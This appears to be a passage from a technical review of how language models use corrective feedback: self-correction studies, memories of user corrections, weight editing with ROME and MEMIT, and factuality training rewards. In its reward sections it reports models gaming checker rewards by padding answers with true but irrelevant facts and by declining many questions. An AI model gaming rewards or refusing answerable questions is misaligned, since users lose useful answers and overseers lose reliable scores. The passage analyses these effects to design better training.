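Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found a link between a model's ability to fix errors and its ability to judge revisions. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the small model, in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed without feedback, but 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to fix. Qwen3-8B was right 67.6% of the time when judging its own revisions, compared with 80.8% for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

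This link is not surprising, because a subtle error is hard to notice in either role. But it means an LLM judge is least reliable on the errors for which users' reports are most useful. Liu, Zhang and Choi found user feedback noisy, but they used a reward model to compare revisions, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that this hid some of the benefit. The problem depends on the models, though. In a smaller test with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the fix in 95.2% of the relevant pairs.

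Telling the judge what to check is a sensible remedy. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the planted errors, where it had the feedback with the solution and agreed well with people. In the bridge example, it would be better to ask the judge whether the revision gives 1932 as the opening year than to ask which answer is better.

### Feedback from a checker

Feedback can also come from a checker. In *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), a model revises the answer using verdicts and evidence from a checker called FactReasoner.

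After extracting the claims and retrieving passages about them, FactReasoner builds a graph that connects claims with passages and passages with one another. A language model or small classifier labels each connection as entailment or contradiction and gives it a probability. Each claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, while a passage from a reliable source might start at 99%. FactReasoner then updates these probabilities using all the connections together. Claims that end above 50% count as true and those below 50% as false. A claim still at 50%, for instance because no passage supports or contradicts it, counts as unverified.

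For the museum answer, the feedback would list "Tom Avery resigned as director of the Harwick Museum in 2013" as false, along with the sentence saying that he stayed until 2019. A model would then rewrite the answer, correcting false claims and removing unverified ones. FactCorrector scores the revised answer and keeps it only if a larger share of its claims is supported. It repeats this until the share reaches a chosen threshold or stops rising.

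An earlier method, RAC, corrects each claim using only the documents retrieved for that claim. FactCorrector uses every passage connected to a false claim, including passages it found while checking other claims. The number of model calls therefore grows with the number of claims times the number of passages, so an answer with 20 claims and 60 passages could need about 1,200 calls in each round.

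To test FactCorrector, the researchers built VELI5, a dataset of 17,522 questions with answers and corrections. The questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the answers are the forum's top-voted replies, and the other half are deliberately false answers generated by Mixtral 8x22B. FactCorrector also generated the corrections, so they are not an independent reference for judging its output.

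The table shows the average share of supported claims in 200 VELI5 answers, before and after correction. "Own knowledge" means the model revised the answer without a checker or a search.

| Model | Before | Own knowledge | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

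FactCorrector raised the share by 0.21 on average, but revision from the model's own knowledge raised it by 0.17, so most of the improvement on this dataset didn't require feedback. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen similar Reddit threads in training.

Outside evidence helped more on 183 biographies written by ChatGPT. The researchers reported relative gains for this set, meaning the change in score divided by the average of the scores before and after. FactCorrector's gains ranged from 0.26 to 0.46 across the four models. Revising from memory gave gains of 0.27 with Mixtral and 0.23 with Llama, but losses of 0.03 with Granite and 0.28 with gpt-oss-120b. This fits the theory that models are unreliable on isolated facts such as dates of birth.

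The scores probably overstate how well FactCorrector works, because FactReasoner both guided the revisions and graded them. Each test also used a single language model for both tasks, which is why the "before" scores in the table differ even though the answers were the same. On a third dataset, other methods often made answers worse. FactCorrector avoided losses there, as expected, because it discards any revision that lowers its own score.

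The results were less favourable in a small human study of 30 corrected VELI5 answers. FactCorrector corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims, but it left only 60.9% of the correct claims intact and lost 27.7% entirely. The answers had on average 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so it fixed about 1.6 wrong claims per answer and lost about 1.2 correct ones. A lost claim may simply be missing from the new version, which is less serious than a new falsehood. But the balance would probably be worse for answers that started with fewer errors.

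The researchers also tested FactCorrector on 100 true claims that came with both supporting and conflicting passages. The correct response was to leave the claims unchanged. An LLM judge found the revised claim equivalent to the original in 87% of cases with Mixtral, 78% with Granite and 60% with Llama. When the models revised from memory, the rate was 17% to 30%.

### Revising without outside help

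Researchers disagree about whether a model can reliably correct itself with no outside information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this intrinsic self-correction. In its experiments, models answered a question, reviewed the answer, and then answered again using the review.

Earlier studies reported large gains from this procedure, but they used the correct answer to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues ran it with and without using the correct answer in this way, allowing up to two rounds of revision. Their tests included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

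| Model and test | First answer | Stops once correct | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the procedure stops at the correct answer, the model can never replace it with a wrong one, so *h* is zero and even random guessing would improve accuracy. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so guessing up to twice more on each wrong answer, without repeating an option, would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

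Without this protection, GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Asking for a review may also suggest that something is wrong and push the model towards another plausible option.

Huang and colleagues also found a weakness in one earlier study's evidence for self-correction, because its request for a revision described the task more fully than the original request had. When they put those instructions in the first request, the score rose to 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%.

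Debate among several copies of a model also did worse than majority voting. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and majority voting 88.2%. A fair test should therefore give both methods the same number of model calls.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that gains from search results, running code or human comments don't show that a model can find its own mistakes. FactCorrector's results and those of Huang and colleagues are therefore compatible.

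### What reasoning models changed

Since 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which they train to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. These models often catch mistakes along the way. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) investigated why ordinary models do this less often.

Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then measured how often the model still reached the correct answer. His measure is

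blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, if accuracy is 80% when the user makes the error and 28% when the model appears to have made it, the blind spot is 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models could correct many of the errors when the user made them, but often failed to when the errors appeared to be their own. For reasoning models, the blind spot was small or negative.

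Training data explains much of the difference. Typical training examples for ordinary models are polished answers that almost never show someone noticing a mistake and correcting it. Tsui continued training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training.

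Most of the errors were in arithmetic and logic, and the main results concern planted errors. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as though a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed the rest because they didn't know the right answer or still failed to notice the problem.

Other evidence suggests that the line between the two kinds of model isn't sharp. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models without reasoning training can also recover from errors planted in their reasoning. On the other side, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that extra rounds of self-correction bring reasoning models only marginal gains, probably because they have already done much of this work before answering. (It counts DeepSeek-V3 as a reasoning model, which is not the usual classification.)

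Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.3% without feedback, which shows that a recent model can find many errors by rereading an answer. But it was revising o3's answers after planting errors in them itself, and it never had to decide whether to leave a correct answer alone. The result therefore doesn't refute Huang and colleagues, because it measures *r* and their main objection was about *h*.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) treats revising a single answer as a choice between keeping the first answer and accepting the revision. A reasoning model can often make that choice for arithmetic by redoing the calculation, but rereading is much less useful for a date that the model never learned.

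### Correct feedback that doesn't lead to a correct answer

Models sometimes fail to correct their answers even when the feedback is accurate. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer in the feedback, which could still explain the mistake.

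The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, on nine tasks. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts, then levelled off below that of an ideal model that used all the feedback. Even the best models finished 15% to 25% short of this target on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and 3% to 8% short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a handful of them can shift its result.

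Detailed feedback still helped a great deal. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 percentage points higher than when it was told only that its answers were wrong.

Jiang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the failures on questions that the Claude models never solved. Depending on the task and model, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to resistance, meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the Claude model didn't use it properly. It attributed most of the rest to poor feedback. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of the classifications.

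The cause of this resistance is unclear. Models that were more confident in their first answers were not noticeably worse at using feedback, and neither the popularity of the subject nor the number of reasoning steps explained the failures. Different models got stuck on different questions. On multiple-choice tests, models often kept returning to one or two options after being told those options were wrong. Generating 25 new answers and discarding those already tried raised accuracy, but not to the target.

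"Resistance" may be a misleading name for some of these failures. If a model doesn't know who wrote a book, even accurate feedback may not help if it leaves out the author's name. No model exceeded 20% on an unfamiliar form of multiplication, which looks more like a lack of skill than resistance to correction.

A user's correction often includes the answer, as in "No, it opened in 1932." The nearest comparison in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues is feedback that gave the solution. With that feedback, Gemini 3 Flash still failed to fix 4.4% of the planted errors, and Qwen3-8B failed to fix about 19%. Models therefore fail less often when the feedback includes the answer, but a developer still has to check that the revised answer contains the correction.

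## Experiments on storing corrections for later answers

A revised answer helps only the user who complained. If someone else asks about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, the model may output 1923 again. To make a correction outlast the conversation without retraining the whole model, a developer can store it in a separate memory and add it to the model's input when a similar question comes in, put it in the documents that the assistant searches, or write it into selected weights of the model.

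*Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) offers a standard for judging such systems. After a correction, later answers should reflect it whenever the question has the same meaning, even if the wording differs, and answers to other questions should not change.

### A memory of complaints

*Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) presents FBNet, an early system of this kind. FBNet corrects the output of proScript, a model that lists the steps needed to reach a goal. For the goal "see an alligator", proScript listed driving to the zoo and getting in the car as steps that could happen in either order. A user might object, "Get in a car before driving."

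FBNet leaves proScript unchanged and adds a memory and a corrector. The memory pairs each faulty plan with the user's complaint about it. The corrector is a language model trained on 843 examples to turn a general complaint into a specific edit, such as swapping two steps. When proScript writes a new plan, FBNet searches the memory for a similar plan and gives the corrector the old complaint along with the new plan.

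Tandon and colleagues first tested the corrector alone, giving it the right complaint for each faulty plan. Its edit exactly matched the reference edit in 38% of cases, compared with 3.5% for a model trained to make edits without complaints. Many of the other edits were valid but worded differently, and they estimate that about 70% were correct. When they gave the corrector a complaint about a different plan that used similar words, exact matches fell to 3%.

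To test the memory, the researchers altered 72 plans, for example by replacing a bus with a train, and mixed them with the originals. FBNet processed the whole set and stored a complaint after each plan. Exact matches on the altered plans rose from 6.9% without feedback to 16.7% with complaints from the memory, and to 22.2% with the right complaint supplied directly. The results are encouraging, but the experiment was small, and these percentages correspond to only 5, 12 and 16 plans.

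It also measured common sense about plans, not factual accuracy. FBNet relies on the assumption that similar mistakes call for the same advice. That is reasonable for "Get in a car before driving", which applies to every car journey, but a correction to a fact usually applies to far fewer questions.

### FLARE, step by step

*Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2025) describes FLARE, a system developed at Intel that stores facts. It works alongside an assistant that already retrieves documents.

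FLARE processes users' comments in batches. Suppose a user writes "No, it opened in 1932." A language model uses this comment and the conversation to write a short question ("When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?") and a factual statement ("The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932"). If the comment doesn't answer the question, as with "That's wrong", the model leaves the statement blank.

The model separately extracts any advice about style, such as a request to include ticket numbers in answers. This separation matters because a request for shorter answers could reasonably apply to many questions, while the date applies to only one.

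GPT-4o then merges entries that repeat or contradict one another, and a filter discards those that nobody could act on. FLARE indexes the remaining entries by their questions and, when a new question arrives, searches this index at the same time as the ordinary documents. If a stored question's similarity to the new one scores above 0.85, FLARE adds that entry's factual statement to the retrieved documents and its style advice to the model's general instructions.

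No step compares the user's claim with outside evidence. The model is instructed to write a statement that is accurate "based on the provided feedback", so a user who insisted on 1923 could get 1923 into the memory. A context-aware checker would fit just before the statement is saved.

Pelc and colleagues tested FLARE on 30 trivia questions about events in 2024 and 2025. An LLM judge scored the answers out of 5, and the average rose from 3.06 to 3.91. In one case, the assistant had named Mikey Madison as the first American of Dominican descent to win an acting Oscar. With a stored correction, it named Zoe Saldaña.

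The scores cover relevance and completeness as well as factual accuracy, so the gain isn't only in accuracy. The researchers also derived the test questions from examples that users had already corrected. The test therefore mainly shows whether FLARE can reuse an answer it has been given, though that is the purpose of its memory.

The third test, on technical questions about wireless products, is more informative. It used 210 comments that real users had written over the course of a year after giving answers a thumbs-down. FLARE retrieved relevant feedback for 76 of 80 reworded questions, or 95%, but used it in only 61% of its answers. For example, one user had explained that a manufacturer used models *a* and *b* but not *c*, but the new answer still listed all three. A developer could address these failures by having a checker compare the draft answer with the retrieved correction.

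### Learning from feedback over time

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether memory systems improve as feedback accumulates. It combined 11 datasets, including legal tasks, research ideas, creative writing and questions about long conversations. A language model played the user and commented on the answers to the training questions. The researchers then tested each system on new questions.

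The researchers compared three specialised memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS) with a much simpler method that saved the feedback conversations as documents and searched them. The simpler method is close to the second route, adding corrections to the document collection. All the systems used the same language model, Qwen3-8B.

None of the three memory systems consistently beat plain document search. On tasks with short inputs and long outputs, the model without memory did better than every system with memory. Results also fluctuated as the systems processed more feedback, especially on legal and academic tasks. MemoryOS usually took more than 17 seconds per case to build its memory.

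Ai and colleagues think the systems did poorly because they store feedback as ordinary facts, when a comment such as "Your summary left out the ruling" is advice about how to do a task. The specialised systems did beat keyword search on Locomo, a dataset of questions about long conversations, the kind of task their developers designed them for.

These results measure task performance, and many of the tasks have no single correct answer. The feedback was also probably better than real users would give, because the simulated user often had the reference answer or the grading criteria. With real users, the memory would store more mistakes.

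### A correction for the wrong edition

Even a correct statement can do harm if the system applies it too widely. In an invented example, a company sells two versions of its Alder router. The second edition of the manual (2022) covers the old router, and the third edition (2025) covers the new one. Holding the reset button for 10 seconds restarts the old router but erases the new one's settings. To restart the new router, the owner holds the button for 3 seconds.

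In March 2026, the owner of an old router asks how to restart it. Using the third edition, the assistant tells her to hold the reset button for 3 seconds. She replies, "No, it's 10 seconds," which is right for her router. The system saves the question "How do you restart an Alder router?" with the answer "Hold the reset button for 10 seconds."

A week later, the owner of a new router asks the same question. The assistant uses the stored correction and tells him to hold the button for 10 seconds, which erases his settings even though the correction was true. Raising the similarity threshold wouldn't help, because the two questions match perfectly.

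A few more stored fields would prevent this.

| Field | Stored value | How the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Old router only | Applies the correction only if the user has that router |
| Source | Manual, second edition | Rechecks the statement, and finds every correction that relies on this edition if the company revises it |
| Date | Edition published 2022, correction received March 2026 | Shows when the statement held and when somebody last confirmed it |

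The condition matters most. If the new user hasn't said which router he has, the assistant should ask or give both answers. The date is useful but can mislead on its own. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), newer feedback replaces older feedback when the two conflict. That suits a user's changing taste in writing, but here the March 2026 correction is newer than the third edition yet applies only to the older product.

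Merging entries carries a similar risk. If another user later writes "No, it's 3 seconds," the two corrections appear to conflict, and a merging step like FLARE's might keep only one. Both are true under different conditions, so the system should keep both and record the conditions for each.

The user in the example didn't mention an edition, so the system has to find it in the conversation or ask her. If it can't determine the edition, it should use the correction only for her. *MindMemOS* (2026) similarly classifies corrections as temporary, specific to a situation or long-term before deciding how to store them.

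The same mix-ups happen in document search, even without user feedback. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a question about a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a widely used programming tool. An ordinary search also returns passages about versions 14 and 16, and the function is marked as deprecated in version 16.

Some experimental evidence suggests that it helps to record when each correction applies. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) tested agents on tasks that resembled earlier ones but needed a different solution. Using a memory that included this information made the outcome worse in 11.8% of cases, compared with 34.2% when the information was left out. The experiment measured task success, but a fact about the wrong router could mislead an assistant in much the same way.

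### Corrections that go out of date

Corrections can also become outdated. FLARE turned one user's complaint into "The current president of the US is Donald Trump as of 2025." The phrase "as of 2025" keeps the statement true after somebody else takes office. Without it, the statement would become false but still match the question. As *PACMI* (2026) points out, an outdated memory can remain highly relevant, so a search based on similarity will keep finding it.

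Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, used 400 scenarios to test whether models notice when new evidence conflicts with something stored earlier. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. They also had trouble recognizing that one change made related memories invalid. For example, if an update changed a router's reset time, a stored troubleshooting guide that included the old time would also need correcting.

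PACMI links each memory to the evidence and other memories it depends on, so the system can find everything a change affects. It also keeps outdated entries, although deleting them would be simpler, because somebody may later ask what the old instructions were.

A language model that repeatedly rewrites the memory can introduce new errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives examples of entries that became too general, such as the advice that changing the state of water outdoors may require a fire source, which would not help someone make ice. Storing the user's original words next to the rewritten entry would let a developer see what had changed.

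### Writing a fact into the weights

The third route changes the model itself. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats a matrix of weights inside the model as a lookup table. The matrix takes in a key, which is a list of numbers representing the subject of a fact, and outputs a value, another list that carries information about that subject. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME and found that edits worked best in the model's middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

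To correct the bridge's opening date, ROME takes the key *k* that the model produces for "Sydney Harbour Bridge". It then searches for a value *v* that makes the model answer 1932, and adds a matrix Δ to the original weights *W* so that

(*W* + Δ)*k* ≈ *v*

Δ is "rank one", meaning it is the product of a single column of numbers and a single row, so it is a very limited change to a large matrix.

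MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Put the new keys in the columns of a matrix *K*, and let *R* be the difference between the desired values and those that *W* currently produces. In the form that *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes, the update solves to

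Δ = *RK*ᵀ(*C* + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹

The matrix *C*, estimated from ordinary text, represents the keys of facts the model already stores. Scaling up *C* protects those facts better but makes the model store the new ones less completely.

A simplified case shows why an edit can affect other facts. With one new fact, and *C* replaced by a number λ times the identity matrix, the output for any other key *k*′ changes by

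(*v* − *Wk*) × (*k* · *k*′)/(λ + *k* · *k*)

The more closely *k*′ resembles *k*, the larger the unwanted change. A developer who corrects a fact about the bridge could therefore also alter a fact about another Sydney landmark, and these changes can add up over thousands of edits.

An edit can also fail to change answers that it should change. MEMIT's developers note that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

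### Do the edits correct real errors?

Early tests of knowledge editing gave very high scores, partly because they didn't check whether the model was already right. On three common datasets, Llama2-7B answered between 37% and 61% of the questions correctly before any editing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that tested self-correction) built HalluEditBench to fix this, and describe it in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024). It contains more than 6,000 questions that one of three small open models had answered wrongly.

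FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, had scored almost 100% on the older datasets but corrected only about 60% of the errors in two of the models. MEMIT's score also fell. Putting the correct fact in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the original weights. It was also the only method that clearly improved answers to other forms of the question, such as rephrased or yes-or-no versions. A memory of stored corrections does essentially the same thing, but it first has to find the right correction.

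Correcting one fact often changed the models' answers to other questions about the same subject. For example, after correcting the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, the researchers asked who its chief executive is. With most methods, fewer than 40% of these other answers stayed the same on two of the models. Adding the fact to the prompt kept about 60% unchanged on Llama3-8B, so even an extra sentence in the prompt can change other answers. The measure counts any change against the method, so some of the changes it counted may have been improvements.

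The prompt method did worse when a user kept objecting to the corrected answer. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT held up well against these objections on two of the three models.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found further problems with the older tests. These tests fed the model the correct words as it answered and cut its answer off at the length of the correct answer. For example, after one edit, a model was asked when April Fools' Day ends and wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd." The older tests would have checked only "April 1st" and counted the answer as correct.

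The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on questions it originally answered wrongly. In the realistic test, the model writes the whole answer without help and an LLM judge marks it. The first three columns of results show performance after a single edit, and the last two show performance after 1,000 edits made one after another.

| Method | Older test | Realistic test | Realistic test, rephrased question | Still correct after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
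|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 56.0% | 57.6% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 56.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 10.3% | 2.2% | 100.0% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 13.8% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

A single ROME edit is moderately useful, but a thousand made in sequence ruin the model. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, although no batch method tested reached 30% for 1,000 edits. Batching also doesn't suit user corrections well, since they arrive over months.

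GRACE keeps its edits outside the original weights, which explains the perfect score in the last column. Its 1.8% score contrasts with its result in HalluEditBench, where it was among the best at correcting errors. Prompt wording probably explains much of the difference. When Yang and colleagues added a task instruction before the question, GRACE's score fell from 99.8% to 41.2% even under the older scoring.

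### Newer editing methods

Some methods from 2026 withstand many more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that its method, StableEdit, remained robust through 500,000 edits on one dataset and 2 million on another. *EngramEdit* (2026), which makes its updates through a "conditional memory", reports high success through 5,000 edits. However, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that most of the methods it compared struggled by 6,000 edits. Whether a model collapses after 1,000 edits therefore depends on the editing method.

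Editing a model can also cause damage that the usual tests don't detect. *Sequential knowledge editing* (Anand, 2026) examined how edited models choose between their own remembered answer and a retrieved passage that contradicts it. Editing made these choices worse, even for unedited facts. Among the quarter of choices in which the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. An assistant edited to fix one date could therefore become more likely to accept false information from a web page about something else.

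In the same study, three of five combinations of model and method fell to chance accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 1,000 edits. Accuracy on the edits themselves was still 100%, and the usual test for side effects showed no problem. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found changes in models' knowledge that standard tests missed.

Reasoning models may pose another difficulty. *CRANE* (2026) tested reasoning models that handle images as well as text. Methods that changed the weights deeply enough to work on new wordings also broke the format of the models' reasoning, while shallower methods didn't generalize.

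### Choosing where to store a correction

The three routes differ in how easily a developer can undo a correction, find out what it affected and pay for it.

| | Separate memory | Document collection | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing a correction | Switch off the entry | Restore the earlier text | Subtract the saved change or reload an older model |
| Auditing | Log which entries each answer received | Log which passages each answer received | Keep a record of edits, because answers don't show which one affected them |
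| Cost | Processing each comment, then an extra search and a longer input | Editing and reindexing the page | Calculating the edit and retesting the whole model, but no added cost per answer |

A developer who subtracts a weight edit would have to retest any later edits, because she calculated them for weights that included the one she removed. Someone without a record of the edits can still learn something about them from the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how the rank-one pattern of a ROME edit can reveal which layer changed, and how the altered matrix can help identify the kind of fact involved.

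Developers should correct errors in the documents they control, because otherwise the assistant may retrieve the uncorrected page along with the correction and have to choose between them. A memory is more useful when the error came from the model or from a page the developers can't change. They also have to control who can add entries, because a hostile user could add false information to a memory that everyone shares.

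Weight editing makes most sense for a model that must work without search, such as one on a device with no connection. For ordinary user corrections, the other two methods are safer on present evidence, because the developer can switch off a bad entry without changing the model. That advantage disappears if the developer has also trained the model on the entry, since deleting it from the memory won't remove what the model learned from it.

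## Experiments on training with feedback and checker scores

A stored correction helps only when somebody asks a matching question. Training on feedback can also change a model's answers to questions that nobody has corrected. For instance, the model might learn to leave out claims it is unsure of, or to sound confident because users like confident answers.

### Turning feedback into training

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on answers that users or a checker approved. The model learns nothing from the rejected ones.

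Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both. Each training example is a question *x* with a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋, such as "1932" and "1923" for the bridge. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability from a frozen copy made before training. DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(*m*)

*m* = β log(π(*y*₊|*x*)/π₀(*y*₊|*x*)) − β log(π(*y*₋|*x*)/π₀(*y*₋|*x*))

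The margin *m* measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. The logistic function σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. Before training, *m* is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "1932" and halves that of "1923", with β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the relative shift, so it also falls if both answers become less likely but the probability of "1923" drops by a larger factor.

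Users rarely supply pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It makes good answers more likely than they were in a frozen copy of the model, and bad answers less likely.

Reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model produces them. It maximizes the average of

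reward − β × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model)

where the second term penalizes the model for drifting too far. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to each question and compares each with the group's average. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, training makes the first more likely and the others less likely. If all four get the same score, the comparison gives no signal.

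### Why precision alone is a poor reward

Tian and colleagues (2023) used a checker in place of human preferences. Their method, FactTune, scored a model's answers with FActScore, formed preference pairs from the scores and trained the model on them with DPO (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*).

FLAME (2024) also changed the fine-tuning stage before DPO. For instructions that call for facts, the model trains on its own answers, because answers from other sources may contain facts it hasn't learned. DPO then favours answers with a higher share of supported claims.

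That share is precision, and a model can raise it by saying less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent this. If an answer contains *T* claims and the checker finds *F* of them supported, then

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*R*

The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail. In the third, *R* is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

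Suppose a user asks for the history of the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The table shows scores for three hypothetical answers, with λ and μ both set to 0.1. Of the three, the judge prefers only the detailed history to the original model's answer.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision alone | First two terms | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is a bridge in Sydney." | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
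| A detailed history | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| General facts about bridges | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Scoring by precision alone ranks the useless one-line answer first. Adding detail to the score ranks the off-topic answer first, and adding relevance ranks the history first. But the relevance bonus equals only about two supported claims. The answer with 20 general facts would score 1.26 and rank first if all of them were supported.

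Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this kind of padding in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of the reward. The table shows averages over six sets of questions, with VeriScore as the checker. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

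| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

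The model with the best precision had the worst win rate, because it added general statements that were true but less relevant. For their main model, the researchers used the precision and relevance terms and left out the detail term.

The precision-only reward didn't shorten the answers here. Amatya and colleagues point out that adding 1 to the denominator already rewards detail. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 1/2, while an answer with 20 scores 20/21.

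DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The researchers had paired answers of similar length so that DPO wouldn't learn to prefer short ones, which suggests that length wasn't its only problem. They used a version of VeriScore for both training and testing and didn't have people check the results, so some of the improvement may reflect VeriScore's biases.

### All-or-nothing rewards

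Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a simpler reward. A language model checks the whole answer against retrieved documents, without splitting it into claims. The reward is 1 if this checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. A claim that the documents don't mention doesn't lower the reward.

The table compares training methods for Qwen3-8B. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of other subjects, and the short ones were replies to factual questions, which the model could decline to answer. AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge to measure general answer quality.

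| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the best answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| LLM judge of general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate. The all-or-nothing reward did best on both accuracy measures and barely changed the AlpacaEval result. The VeriScore reward in this comparison appears to lack a relevance term, which may explain its poor win rate.

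The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model declined to answer 55.2%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, it did as well as before, so training hadn't erased the facts.

This reward strongly encourages the model to say little, because every extra claim is another chance to fail, while "I don't know" always earns 1. By itself, the reward favours declining every question the model could get wrong, and only the penalty for drifting from the original model prevents this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty too low, the model started giving short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty solved the problem.

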